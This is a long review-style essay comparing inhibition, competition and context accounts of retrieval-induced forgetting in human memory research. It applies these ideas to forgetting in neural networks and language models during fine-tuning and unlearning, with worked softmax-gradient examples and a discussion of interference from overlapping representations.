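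Integration reduces the effect more clearly. Bäuml and Kliegl describe an experiment in which people looked for similarities between the practised and unpractised members of a category, and then showed no retrieval-induced forgetting. For text passages, the average effect was 0.01 when the sentences were in a coherent order and 0.25 when they were jumbled. Both theories are consistent with this, because two facts that belong to one connected memory support each other's recall and compete less.

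If suppression takes mental effort, anything that uses up that effort should protect the unpractised words. Bäuml and Kliegl describe an experiment by Román and colleagues (2009) in which people did a second task while they practised. Recall of the practised words improved as usual, but recall of the unpractised ones did not fall. Under competition theory it should have fallen, because the rival words had become stronger. Hulbert and Anderson also cite experiments on rodents in which temporarily disabling the prefrontal cortex, a region that supports control of behaviour, abolished retrieval-induced forgetting.

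Comparisons between groups of people are less clear. Older adults and young children, who supposedly have weaker inhibitory control, showed nearly as much forgetting as young adults. In the five samples that controlled for output interference, patients with conditions thought to impair inhibitory control, including schizophrenia and depression, showed no such forgetting. Their comparison groups showed an effect of 0.22, but the difference was not significant.

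### Looking for suppression in the brain

Recall scores show only that a word has become harder to produce. In 2015 Maria Wimber and colleagues tried to observe the suppression itself with a brain scanner. They taught 24 people to associate each of several words with two pictures. The word "sand", for example, was paired first with a photograph of Marilyn Monroe and then with one of a hat. In the scanner, people saw "sand" and pictured Monroe. Over four rounds, their brain activity came to resemble the pattern for the Monroe photograph more and that for the hat less. They later did worse at telling the hat from a similar picture.

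In *Does inhibition cause forgetting after selective retrieval?*, Potter, Huszar and Huber (2018) reanalysed the data. They argued that attributing the forgetting to suppression requires showing that people forgot the suppressed pictures more than the pictures they had practised. The original analysis found this ($p = 0.041$), but it counted every missing response as wrong, even though a person who remembers nothing and guesses between two pictures is right half the time. People failed to respond on 5.2% of trials with suppressed pictures and only 2.7% of trials with the matching baseline pictures. After Potter and colleagues removed the missing responses, the $p$-value rose to 0.106.

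This correction reduced the forgetting of the suppressed pictures from 7 percentage points to 5. When Potter and colleagues repeated the memory task without the scanner, they found no forgetting in any of their attempts. The attempt closest to the original was a preregistered experiment with 48 people, which had a better than 95% chance of detecting a drop of 4 points. Ordinary retrieval-induced forgetting appears in hundreds of samples, so this failure casts little doubt on the basic effect, but it removes what had looked like direct evidence that suppressed brain activity causes the forgetting.

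### Trying not to remember

Anderson and Collin Green developed another test of inhibition in 2001, the think/no-think task. People first learn pairs such as "plane–doctor". They then see some of the first words again, with instructions either to recall the second word or to keep it out of mind for about four seconds. The remaining pairs, which they do not see at this stage, serve as a baseline. Anderson and Green found that on a final test, people recalled fewer of the words they had been told to keep out of mind than baseline words, even with independent cues, such as "nurse" for "doctor".

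Simple competition explains the first result but not the second. A person who sits quietly whenever "plane" appears may learn to associate "plane" with sitting quietly. This response then competes with "doctor", but it has no link to "nurse".

Tomlinson, Huber and colleagues (2009), in *An interference account of cue-independent forgetting in the no-think paradigm*, showed how competition could produce both results. In the original SAM model, rivals interfere with sampling a memory but not with recovering the word from it. Tomlinson and colleagues let rivals interfere with recovery too. When "plane" appears, a person may sample the memory of "doctor" despite the instructions, but not recover the word. If the person then sits quietly, that response becomes linked to the half-retrieved memory itself. It will then compete with the word "doctor" when any cue, including "nurse", leads to this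 memory.

In their model the chance of recovering the word is

$$P_{\text{recover}} = \frac{r}{r + o + 1}$$

where $r$ is the strength of the link from the memory to the word and $o$ is the strength of its link to the other response. Their best estimate of $r$ for weakly learned pairs was 5.9. For baseline pairs $o$ is 0, and the chance of recovery is 0.86. For suppressed pairs $o$ is 1.0, which lowers it to 0.75. The cue "nurse" leads to the memory with a probability of 0.55 in both cases. Predicted recall from "nurse" therefore falls from 0.47 to 0.41, although nothing has weakened the memory or its link to the word.

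If interference explains why suppressing an answer impairs later recall, any other response to the cue should impair it as much. Tomlinson and colleagues tested 84 students, who had to press Enter quickly for some cue words and avoid thinking of the answer for others. The students had learned half the pairs of cues and answers until they recalled them once, and the rest until they recalled them three times.

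| Test | Initial learning | Baseline | Not thinking | Pressing Enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cue | Recalled once | 73% | 60% | 62% |
| Original cue | Recalled three times | 86% | 83% | 82% |
| Independent cue | Recalled once | 54% | 44% | 49% |
| Independent cue | Recalled three times | 50% | 48% | 45% |
| Recognition | Recalled once | 94% | 92% | 93% |
| Recognition | Recalled three times | 94% | 95% | 96% |

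Pressing Enter did not differ significantly from not thinking, and the two together caused significant forgetting with both kinds of recall cue. Recognition did not suffer. The model predicts this because a person who sees the word "doctor" does not need to recover it. But recognition scores were close to the maximum, which makes a small loss hard to detect. The model's predictions came close to the observed scores, but a formal test of fit rejected the model. Tomlinson and colleagues claim that forgetting with an independent cue is not enough to prove inhibition, but they do not claim to have refuted it.

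Their procedure had two weaknesses. First, the students had to learn by trial and error which task went with each word, and after 19 rounds they still chose correctly only 84% of the time. Because they had first learned to answer "doctor" to "plane", they may often have started to recall the word and then stopped themselves, which is what people are told to do in the no-think task. Second, they always took the independent-cue test after the test with the original cues, and the earlier test could have affected their answers.

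Later experiments corrected both weaknesses and gave the two tasks to separate groups of 40 people. When people had to work out the task by trial and error, pressing the space bar caused about as much forgetting as suppression did. When another 80 people knew what to do from the colour of the word, only suppression caused forgetting. In the two experiments combined, pressing the space bar caused no reliable forgetting when the independent cues came first.

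Pressing a key is therefore not enough to cause forgetting. The recovery model may still be consistent with this result, because it predicts forgetting only if people sample the old memory before they respond. Someone who simply presses the space bar on seeing a red word may never sample the old memory, while people who are trying not to think of "doctor" may well do so. The later experiments remove the main evidence for the recovery model, but they do not show that inhibition causes the remaining forgetting.

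The think/no-think task also may not reliably cause forgetting. Wiechert, Loewy and colleagues (2023), in *Suppression-induced forgetting*, ran a preregistered replication with 150 people, using a procedure they developed in consultation with researchers who had published on the effect. An experimenter supervised each person by video call. Suppressed words were no harder to recall than baseline words. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations with the original cues and 0.06 with independent ones, and the data were 7.8 and 5.7 times more likely, respectively, if there was no effect than if there was one.

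This is a stronger null result than most, because Wiechert and colleagues planned to keep testing people until the evidence clearly favoured one side on both tests. They acknowledge that running the task online may have weakened the effect. They cite a 2021 meta-analysis of clinical comparisons by Stramaccia and colleagues, which found an average effect of 0.31 with the original cues but too few independent-cue results to average. It also found signs that some null results for healthy people were missing from the literature. The case for inhibition is weaker here than in retrieval-induced forgetting, because it is less certain that there is an effect to explain.

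### A change of context

Jonker, Seli and MacLeod proposed in 2013 that retrieval-induced forgetting happens because people search for a word in the wrong context, which requires neither suppression nor a stronger competing memory. In their account, people store the studied words together with the mental context of the study stage, and practice takes place in a different context. At the final test, "fruit" reminds people of practice because they saw it there many times, so they search for "lemon" in the practice context, where it never appeared. "Drinks" did not appear during practice, so it reminds them of the study stage, where they can find "rum" and "vodka".

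On this account, the memory of "lemon" is intact, as in competition theory, but the amount of forgetting need not depend on how strong "orange" has become. The account can therefore explain why impossible practice causes forgetting, since people still see the word "fruit" during practice. Forgetting with independent cues is harder to explain, because "monkey" was not part of practice and should not bring the practice context back unless people silently think of "fruit" when they see it.

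Some experiments reduce the role of context by having people think up new fruits during practice instead of recalling the ones they studied. At the final test, every word they need then obviously comes from the study stage, so they should search there. If most of the forgetting came from searching the wrong context, this change should reduce it. Murayama and colleagues found an average effect of 0.29 in 28 such samples, no smaller than usual. This counts against the context account but doesn't rule it out, because a cue may still sometimes bring back the wrong context even when people know where to search.

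Context does seem to matter when practice comes later. In the usual experiment, people practise within about five minutes of studying. Bäuml and Kliegl describe experiments in which practice began 20 minutes to a few days after study, and practising some words improved recall of the others. They think that after a long wait, recalling a few words brings back the study context and makes the rest easier to recall. Neither suppression nor blocking would produce an improvement on its own.

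### Two causes of one effect

Bäuml and Kliegl conclude that both inhibition and blocking contribute to retrieval-induced forgetting. They rely partly on Rupprecht and Bäuml (2016), who compared ordinary recall practice with the harder task in which people complete "___–ball". Both kinds of practice lowered recall of the unpractised words, but only ordinary recall practice, in which the words compete, also lowered recognition.

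Rupprecht and Bäuml explain this with a two-factor account. Inhibition acts during practice, only when words compete, and weakens the memory itself, so the loss shows up on many kinds of test. Blocking acts during the final test. It impairs recall most when people have to search with a broad cue, such as a category name, and has little effect when they see the word itself. On this account, blocking would explain the forgetting that Raaijmakers and Jakab found without competition.

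The two-factor account also suggests why the effect is smaller with independent cues, which may remove the blocking and leave only the loss due to inhibition. Murayama and colleagues consider this explanation and another, in which people suppress both the memory of "lemon" and its link to "fruit". An independent cue does not use that link, so a test with one would measure only part of the inhibition.

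## What the two accounts would mean inside a neural network

In the two-factor account, forgetting has one cause in the memory itself and another at recall. Researchers can examine these separately in a network, the first in the weights that hold an association and the second in the logits of the competing outputs.

### Two questions about a lost answer

Suppose a model answered a question correctly before fine-tuning but not after. Fine-tuning may or may not have changed the stored association, meaning the weights that lead from the question to the old answer. The old answer could be kept from appearing by a stronger competing answer or by something that suppresses the old answer itself. Either is possible whether or not the stored association has changed.

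| What lowers the output | Association intact | Association damaged |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger rival | Competition | Competition and overwriting together |
| Something acting against the target | Inhibition of the output | Inhibition of the memory itself |
| Neither | Shared loss of access | Overwriting alone |

McGeoch's theory of response competition belongs in the top left cell, and Melton and Irwin's addition of unlearning moves it to the top right. Anderson's theory belongs in the middle right cell, because he holds that people weaken the memory of "lemon" itself.

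In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) used small networks to show that an output near zero is compatible with either account. Each network compresses 16 input features into four numbers and reconstructs all 16 from them. After this training, they added a penalty on the output for one feature, B. In one version, they froze the weights that compress the input, so the internal signal for B could not change. The output for B still fell almost to zero. They then restored only the bias, a constant that the network adds to B's score, to its old value.

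Recovery here is the chance that an input containing B gets a higher B output than an input without it, so 0.5 is guessing. Restoring the bias raised this from 0.505 to 0.815, averaged over 100 networks. In another version, the compressing weights trained as fast as the rest, and the internal signal for B shrank to about a hundredth of its original strength. Restoring the bias then left recovery at chance (0.501), though more flexible predictors, trained separately to find B in the network's internal numbers, could still partly detect it.

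Training only the other 15 outputs could also weaken the signal for B, even with no loss on B's own output. This is overwriting without a rival or a penalty. One attempted repair raised B's output but scored 0.159, because the output rose more for inputs that did not contain B. In other experiments, then, a forgotten answer that becomes more frequent has not necessarily been recovered. To count as recovered, it has to appear for the right questions and stay absent for the wrong ones, much as Tulving and Pearlstone had to show that their students were not simply guessing.

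The same training can also first make a memory lose out to its rivals and later damage the memory itself. Luo and colleagues trained models on an artificial grammar in which several interchangeable rules could express each symbol, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of the rules. Nothing in the training penalised the dropped rules. In one set of models, the share of dropped rules in the generated text soon fell from about half to almost zero. The models still treated a dropped rule in the input as equivalent to the others, and lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training. Luo and colleagues attribute the late loss to noise that accumulates in the weight updates, so by that stage the damage no longer depended on competition from the other rules.

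### How "suppression" changes sides

Luo and colleagues call the fast stage "suppression". Many psychologists would call it competition, because the models had learned to favor other rules but retained the old ones. The two terms lead people to describe the same evidence in opposite ways.

*On the Status of Inhibitory Mechanisms in Cognition* (Anderson and Spellman, 1995) says that inhibitory mechanisms "deactivate mental representations". If a new cue brings a word back, psychologists therefore count that as evidence against inhibition and for competition.

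Machine learning researchers usually mean the opposite by suppression. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers. They identified features specific to the supposedly forgotten class in the middle layers and used them to steer the classifier's processing. For most methods, this restored much of the forgotten information, so they concluded that these methods had only suppressed it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, likewise separates methods intended to remove knowledge from methods intended to suppress it by changing the prompt, the hidden representations or the logits. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", calls suppression "an output-distribution intervention, not a deletion criterion", since a model that no longer produces a given sentence may still know its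 content.

When a new prompt recovers a lost answer, a psychologist may say that the memory was never suppressed, while a machine learning researcher may say that it was only suppressed. Both agree that the memory survived, but neither has shown why the original prompt failed. Fine-tuning might have taught the model a different answer to the English version of a question, or taught it to block the old answer whenever the question is in English. Asking in French could recover the old answer in either case.

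If no prompt gets the model to produce the answer, the cause is also ambiguous. Training may have overwritten the association, inhibited the memory, or left the memory intact but blocked certain words from the output whatever the prompt.

### Removing the rival

Removing the rival answer is a more direct way to detect competition. Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question: the old answer with a logit of 3, a rival with a logit of 1, and another answer with a logit of 0. The old answer has a probability of 0.84. Suppose one kind of training raises the rival's logit by 3, and another instead lowers the old answer's logit by 3.

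| | Old answer | Rival | Other answer | Old answer, rival excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Rival raised by 3 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Old answer lowered by 3 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

The old answer becomes about equally unlikely in both cases, but the two cases differ in the last column, where the experimenter excludes the rival by forbidding its token and letting softmax divide the probability among the rest. If only the rival had grown stronger, the old answer returns to 0.95, the same as it would have been before. If something had lowered the old answer's score, it only ties with the other remaining answer.

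The test needs at least three answers. With only two, as in the earlier example with a French and an English word, excluding the rival would leave the old answer with a probability of 1 in both cases. Because the test compares the old answer with the remaining alternatives, it can't distinguish raising the rival's logit by 3 from lowering all the others by 3. Both changes produce the same probabilities, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If training lowered every logit except the rival's by the same amount, the test result would therefore indicate competition.

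A score of 0.50 doesn't prove inhibition either, because overwriting could also have lowered the old answer's logit. Excluding the rival answer can show how much of the forgetting is due to competition, but finding the cause of the rest requires other tests.

### What ordinary training does to the old answer

Real fine-tuning does not choose between these two changes. The usual loss, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the correct token. When the training data contain the rival, with logit $z_r$, the loss is

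$$L = -\log p_r = -z_r + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The slope of this loss with respect to any logit $z_k$ has two parts. The first term contributes −1 if $k$ is the rival and nothing otherwise. The second contributes $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is the probability $p_k$. Together,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the rival and 0 for every other answer. Training moves against the slope. If it could adjust the logits directly, a step with learning rate $\eta$ would raise the rival by $\eta(1 - p_r)$ and lower every other answer by $\eta$ times its own probability. In the example, the rival rises by $0.89\eta$, the old answer falls by $0.84\eta$ and the other answer falls by only $0.04\eta$.

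*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how single training steps change a network's predictions, describes the upward push as intended. The downward pushes arise because probabilities must sum to one. *Gradient Dissent in Language Model Training and Saturation* splits the same gradient into an attractive part, which raises the correct token, and a repulsive part, which lowers the others.

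Ordinary training therefore mixes the two pure cases. After two steps with $\eta = 1$, the rival's logit has risen by 1.48 and the old answer's has fallen by 1.38. The old answer's probability is then 0.28, almost the same as when only the rival changed. Excluding the rival raises it to 0.85, between the 0.95 for pure competition and the 0.50 for a weakened answer.

The downward push is a form of interference, because it comes from learning something else. It also resembles Melton and Irwin's unlearning, because the wrong answers the model is most likely to give weaken the most.

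This undermines one of the four signs that Anderson took as evidence of inhibition, the greater forgetting of words that compete more strongly. When a model trains on "orange" as a continuation of "fruit", the loss pushes "banana" down harder than "guava" if the model gave "banana" a higher probability. This happens without any separate process that detects competitors and selects them for suppression, so the pattern can't be used to distinguish inhibition from interference in a network. If the brain corrects its predictions in a similar way, the pattern doesn't require a control process in people either.

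Training directly against the old answer by gradient ascent reverses the signs of the usual updates, so in the example the answer's logit falls by $0.16\eta$ in the first step. The size of the push is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the old answer's probability, so it grows as the answer becomes less likely. When the model learns a rival answer instead, the push on the old answer is $p$, which shrinks as the old answer becomes less likely. Gradient ascent can therefore keep lowering the old answer's logit long after interference would have stopped.

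But even gradient ascent strengthens rivals. In the example, it raises the rival by $0.11\eta$ and the other answer by $0.04\eta$. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a related "squeezing effect". It proves that, in a simple softmax classifier, most of the probability taken from the penalised answer goes to whichever other answer was already most likely. A model that has unlearned something in this way may therefore strongly favour a competing answer that nobody trained it to give.

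These calculations treat each logit as if training could move it independently. In a language model, all the logits depend on shared weights, so a training step also changes answers to other questions and can move the logits of similar answers in the same direction. Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a network that classifies handwritten digits. Training it on a picture of a 4 also makes it more likely to classify a 9 as a 4, but hardly changes how it classifies a 0, which looks less like a 4.

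Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied words with nearly the same meaning. A training step moves the final hidden representation towards the output weights of the trained word and away from the average of all the candidates' weights, in which likelier candidates count for more. In one of their models, the weights for "longing" and "yearning" have an overlap of 0.85, where 1 means they point in the same direction. If the old answer and the rival in the example overlapped that much, and the third answer overlapped with neither, one step would lower the old answer by only $0.09\eta$ instead of $0.84\eta$, and the rival would gain only $0.17\eta$. How far training lowers an old answer therefore depends on how similar it is to the new one as well as on how strongly it competes. In some of the paper's ten test contexts, the loss kept falling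 during fine-tuning but the correct word never overtook its near-synonym.

### A network model of retrieval-induced forgetting

Psychologists have built a neural network in which competition between memories leaves some of them lastingly weaker. *A Neural Network Model of Retrieval-Induced Forgetting* (Norman, Newman and Detre, 2007) simulates people who study "fruit–pear" and "fruit–apple" and then practise recalling "pear". In the model, a memory is a pattern of units that excite one another. One part stores general knowledge and another stores particular events.

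The model also contains inhibition in the neuroscientist's sense, a momentary brake on activity that keeps all but the most strongly excited units silent. This brake does not itself cause any forgetting. The learning rule varies its strength and changes the connections according to what happens:

1. The network settles on "pear", with the brake at its normal level.
2. The brake tightens. Any units of "pear" that have little support fall silent, and the rule strengthens their connections.
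3. The brake loosens. Units of "apple" that had narrowly lost become active, and the rule weakens their connections to the other active units.

Each change in a connection follows the equation

$$\Delta w = \varepsilon\,(X^{+}Y^{+} - X^{-}Y^{-})$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the activities of the two connected units, $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate, and the plus and minus signs mark the better and worse states of the network. The cross-entropy slope has a similar form, since it also compares the desired output with the one that the network was inclined to give.

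After practice, the units of "apple" support one another less, so the network has trouble settling on "apple" from any cue, including "red". Anderson's inhibition theory predicts the same result, but here only connections have changed, as in Melton and Irwin's unlearning. Their older theory treated each word as a single node, so unlearning could only cut the link from "fruit" to "apple", and "red" should still have worked. When a word is made up of many small features, weakening the links among them weakens the word itself. Independent cues therefore cannot distinguish unlearning from inhibition in a network that spreads its memories over many units, as language models do.

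Norman and colleagues also switched off parts of the learning. When the test cue included part of the word, forgetting persisted if the network learned only while the brake was loose, but disappeared if it learned only while the brake was tight. Strengthening "pear" was therefore not enough to block "apple". When the cue was only the category name, blocking also contributed to forgetting. Bäuml and Kliegl's two-factor account draws the same distinction between broad and specific cues.

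The model works without executive control. Norman and colleagues accept that the prefrontal cortex can influence which memories compete, but they argue that competition is enough to weaken the loser. In experiments on rodents, disabling this region abolished the forgetting, which counts against that view unless the memories also stopped competing.

Norman and colleagues' model also explains why recalling "pear" should harm "apple" more than rereading "fruit–pear" does. Both end with the network in the same state, so a learning rule that used only the final state would treat them alike. Their rule responds to how close "apple" came to being activated instead of "pear", and it comes closer when the cue gives only part of "pear". Cross-entropy also responds to competition, because it uses the probabilities that a language model computes before it is given the answer. But in training the model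 predicts every token this way, so all reading is a kind of recall practice, and the contrast between recall and rereading has no simple counterpart in fine-tuning.

When Norman and colleagues made the patterns for different words share half their units in both parts of the network, rereading some words was enough to cause what they call catastrophic forgetting of others. Rereading caused no such forgetting when the patterns overlapped little or when the network had its usual settings.

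These simulations show that weakened connections can produce the main findings on retrieval-induced forgetting, but not that the brain works this way. Norman and colleagues aimed to match the general pattern of results more than exact scores. They also had to change one setting, the weight given to context, to reproduce both the finding that rare category members are not forgotten and the finding that newly learned pairs are. Hiatt and Jones, in *An associative learning account for retrieval-induced forgetting*, fitted a recent dataset with a simpler model, in which strengthening a cue's link to one word weakens its links to the others. Weakening only those links would not by itself explain forgetting when memory is tested with an independent cue.

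### Interference within a prompt

Language models also confuse pieces of information that appear together in one prompt. This is separate from catastrophic forgetting, because the weights do not change and the original text is still in the prompt.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, adapted the A-B, A-C design to compare 39 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their prompts listed 46 categories and repeatedly assigned each a new value. For example, "visual art" might be "impressionism" first and "baroque" later. The models then had to give either the first or the latest value of each category. With three values per category, they averaged about 94% on both tasks. With 300, they averaged 25% on the first value and 3% on the latest.

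All 39 models recalled the first values better overall than the latest ones, so old information interfered with recall of new information more than the reverse. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable experiments. The gap varied greatly between models. On a combined score with a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for latest ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170.

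When models got the latest value wrong, 56% of their answers were other values from the same category, and under 1% were made up. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, found similar errors in an earlier set of models. Those models' accuracy on the latest value fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of values, and telling them to ignore the outdated values barely helped.

Chattaraj and Raj suggest that later values overwrite the first one, since models that failed to give the first value often gave no value at all. This is unlikely to be literally true, because the models they tested compute each token's representation only from the text up to that token. Later text therefore cannot change how a model represented the first value. The failure must arise when the model selects among the values, which makes it much closer to competition than to overwriting.

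Fine-tuning can change the representations themselves, and when it does, the new learning usually harms the old. To find out what fine-tuning did to a fact, an experimenter should therefore keep both the old and the new answer out of the test prompt. Otherwise, the model could fail because the two answers compete in the prompt, even if the old one is still intact in its weights.

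## The case for interference in fine-tuning on new facts

Fine-tuning data usually contain some facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested how learning such facts affects the facts a model already knows. Nothing in their training data mentioned the old facts they tested or penalised the answers to them, so any forgetting had to be a side effect of other learning.

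### New facts and lost facts

Kaplan and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Qwen 2.5, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. The questions covered four kinds of fact, such as the country a place is in. To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question 20 times, with different examples in the prompt each time. They counted a fact as known if the model always got it right and as unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on other known facts held out of training.

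In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Then it began to learn the unknown facts, and its accuracy on the held-out facts fell by about 15 points, to 78%. The decline levelled off once the model had learned the new facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts only, its accuracy on the held-out facts was still about 96% at the end of training. In two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, accuracy fell by 11 to 12 points when the models learned unknown facts.

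Limiting which weights could change gave a similar result. A language model's layers contain attention weights, which carry information between tokens, and feed-forward weights, which process each token separately. When only the attention weights could change, the model learned the format but just 1% of the new facts, and it kept 93% of the held-out facts. When only the feed-forward weights could change, it learned 94% of the new facts and kept 78% of the held-out ones, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

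### City-like names and random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations of forgetting in models fine-tuned on new facts. Fine-tuning trains the model to answer every question, so it may learn to answer even when it has not learned the answer. New facts may take up limited storage and displace old ones. Or learning a new fact may disturb old facts whose internal representations overlap with that of the new one.

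Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each a real country at random. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from "Bergamo" and "Pasadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every invented fact in both conditions. Training on a million city-like names lowered accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points, while training on identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points, however many there were. In another experiment with a million facts, they replaced the real countries with invented country names or random labels. City-like places still lowered accuracy by 38 to 41 points, and identifiers by about 4.

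If a general habit of answering or a shortage of storage had caused the damage, it should have been equal in both conditions, because both sets contained the same number of facts with the same kinds of answers.

They also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of a city-like name with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they compared the model's representations of the invented names with those of real cities using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind.

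| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Drop on held-out facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Forgetting increased with the similarity already present in the model before training. This is the best evidence that overlap matters, because the effect is graded and does not depend on one odd feature of the identifiers.

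Some versions of the answering habit could still explain the results. A model might learn to guess a country whenever it sees an unfamiliar name that looks like a city, and the habit might spread to real cities in proportion to how much they resemble those names. That would still be interference, since learning something else causes the harm, but it would change how the model answers without necessarily changing what it has stored.

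Kaplan and colleagues also measured how much the representations of held-out places changed direction during training, using 1 minus the cosine similarity between old and new. In a middle layer, this drift reached about 5% in the first epoch, while the model was learning the format. It stayed there when the model learned identifiers but rose to about 11% when it learned city-like names. The representations also moved relative to one another.

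### Why overlap would cause forgetting

To explain these results, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's factual knowledge as an associative memory, a matrix that links subjects to answers. Each subject $x$, such as Milan, has a key $k_x$, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Each answer $y$ has output weights $u_y$, which the model uses to compute its logit. The matrix adds up one product for every stored fact:

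$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^{\top}$$

where $f(x)$ is the stored answer for subject $x$. The logit of answer $y$ for subject $x$ is then

$$s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x$$

and the model gives the answer with the highest logit. If all keys were at right angles, each would retrieve only its own answer. Real keys overlap, so asking about one subject also retrieves a little of what the matrix holds about others.

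Now the model trains on a new fact $j$, with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$. Carried back from the logits to the matrix, the cross-entropy slope $p_k - y_k$ makes one training step with learning rate $\eta$ add

$$\Delta W_j = \eta\,(u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j)\,k_{x_j}^{\top}$$

Here $\bar{u}_j$ is the average of all the answers' output weights, with more likely answers counting for more. The update is called rank-one because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. It strengthens the link from the new key to the new answer and weakens the links to the answers to which the model had given high probability.

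To find the effect on an old subject $h$, one multiplies the update by that subject's key. The logit of answer $y$ changes by

$$u_y^{\top}\,\Delta W_j\,k_h = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j\rangle \cdot \rho_{jh}, \qquad \rho_{jh} = \langle k_{x_j}, k_h\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for multiplying two lists number by number and adding the products. The first product depends on the answers and is the same for every old subject. Only $\rho_{jh}$, the overlap between the two keys, depends on which old fact is at risk.

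Suppose that for Milan, the logit of Italy is 2 higher than that of Greece, and the model is then trained for one step on the fact that Bergadena is in Greece. Before this step, its probabilities for Bergadena are 0.1 for Greece and 0.3 for Italy. If the answers' output weights have length 1 and are at right angles, the answer effect is 0.9 for Greece and −0.3 for Italy. With an overlap of 0.7 and a learning rate of 1, the step raises Greece's logit for Milan by 0.63 and lowers Italy's by 0.21, so Italy's lead shrinks from 2 to 1.16. With an overlap of 0.1, it would shrink only to 1.88.

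With many new facts, the pushes partly cancel. Kaplan and colleagues simplify the sum by assuming that every new fact has a different answer, so the direct push on any one answer stays limited. What accumulates is a side effect. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the output weights of different answers overlap slightly by chance, so each update also nudges unrelated answers up or down. These nudges add up like the steps of a random walk, and their typical total is at most proportional to $\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}$, where $S_h$ is the sum of the squared overlaps:

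$$S_h = \sum_j \rho_{jh}^2$$

The model forgets the old fact when the accumulated changes exceed its margin $m_h$, the lead that the right answer had over its strongest rival before training. This gives the forgetting rule

$$P(\text{forget } h) \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right)$$

where $g$ is a function that falls as the fraction grows. Forgetting should therefore increase with the learning rate and the summed overlap, and decrease with the margin and the number of dimensions.

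### How well the rule holds

The rule fits the graded series and explains why more city-like names do more harm. Its prediction about margins also has some support. Accuracy fell by 21 points on facts that the model had answered correctly only with some prompts, which should have had smaller margins, and by 13 points on well-known facts.

Facts that the model barely knew behaved differently. Its accuracy on them was about 16% before training and 14% after ordinary fine-tuning with new facts, but under 5% after training on well-known facts alone. New facts cannot have caused the larger drop, because that training included none. The drop looks more like retrieval-induced forgetting, although in people this usually affects strong memories more than weak ones.

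The rule also fails if one uses the measured similarities directly as overlaps. For 10,000 city-like names, $S_h$ cannot exceed 10,000, because no squared cosine exceeds 1. For a million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45, $S_h$ is at least 200,000. The rule would predict more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names.

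This is probably because much of the 0.45 comes from a component that all the representations share. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built an associative memory in which such a component shifts all old facts together, while overlap between particular facts slowly erodes them. Kaplan and colleagues spread the countries about evenly over the invented places, so the shifts caused by a shared component should have largely cancelled out. Forgetting would then be predicted by the overlap that remains after removing that component, which Kaplan and colleagues did not measure.

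Some of Kaplan and colleagues' assumptions are also unrealistic, as they acknowledge. In the experiments, many invented places shared each country. The derivation holds the keys fixed, but the drift results show that training moves them. It also adds up the effects of small steps as if each effect were proportional to the size of the step. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested an approximation of this kind on models with up to 14 billion weights. Its predictions of how small weight changes would affect a fact's margin had correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 with the actual effects, but all five predictions of forgetting based on it failed. In one model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any on which they had checked the approximation. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that their rule predicts which conditions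 cause more forgetting, and a stronger claim would not be justified.

Overlap also does not always do harm. If Bergadena were in Italy, the same update would strengthen the right answer for Milan. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) analysed a small model that learns two tasks in turn, and found that the second task does most damage to features that both tasks use in conflicting ways. Features that the second task doesn't use are unharmed unless something else weakens them, such as a pull on all weights towards zero. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) reports simulations in which forgetting was worst when two tasks were moderately similar, though in another setting it fell as similarity rose. Kaplan and colleagues assigned countries at random, so similar names usually had conflicting answers, and their experiments do not show what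 overlap does when the answers agree.

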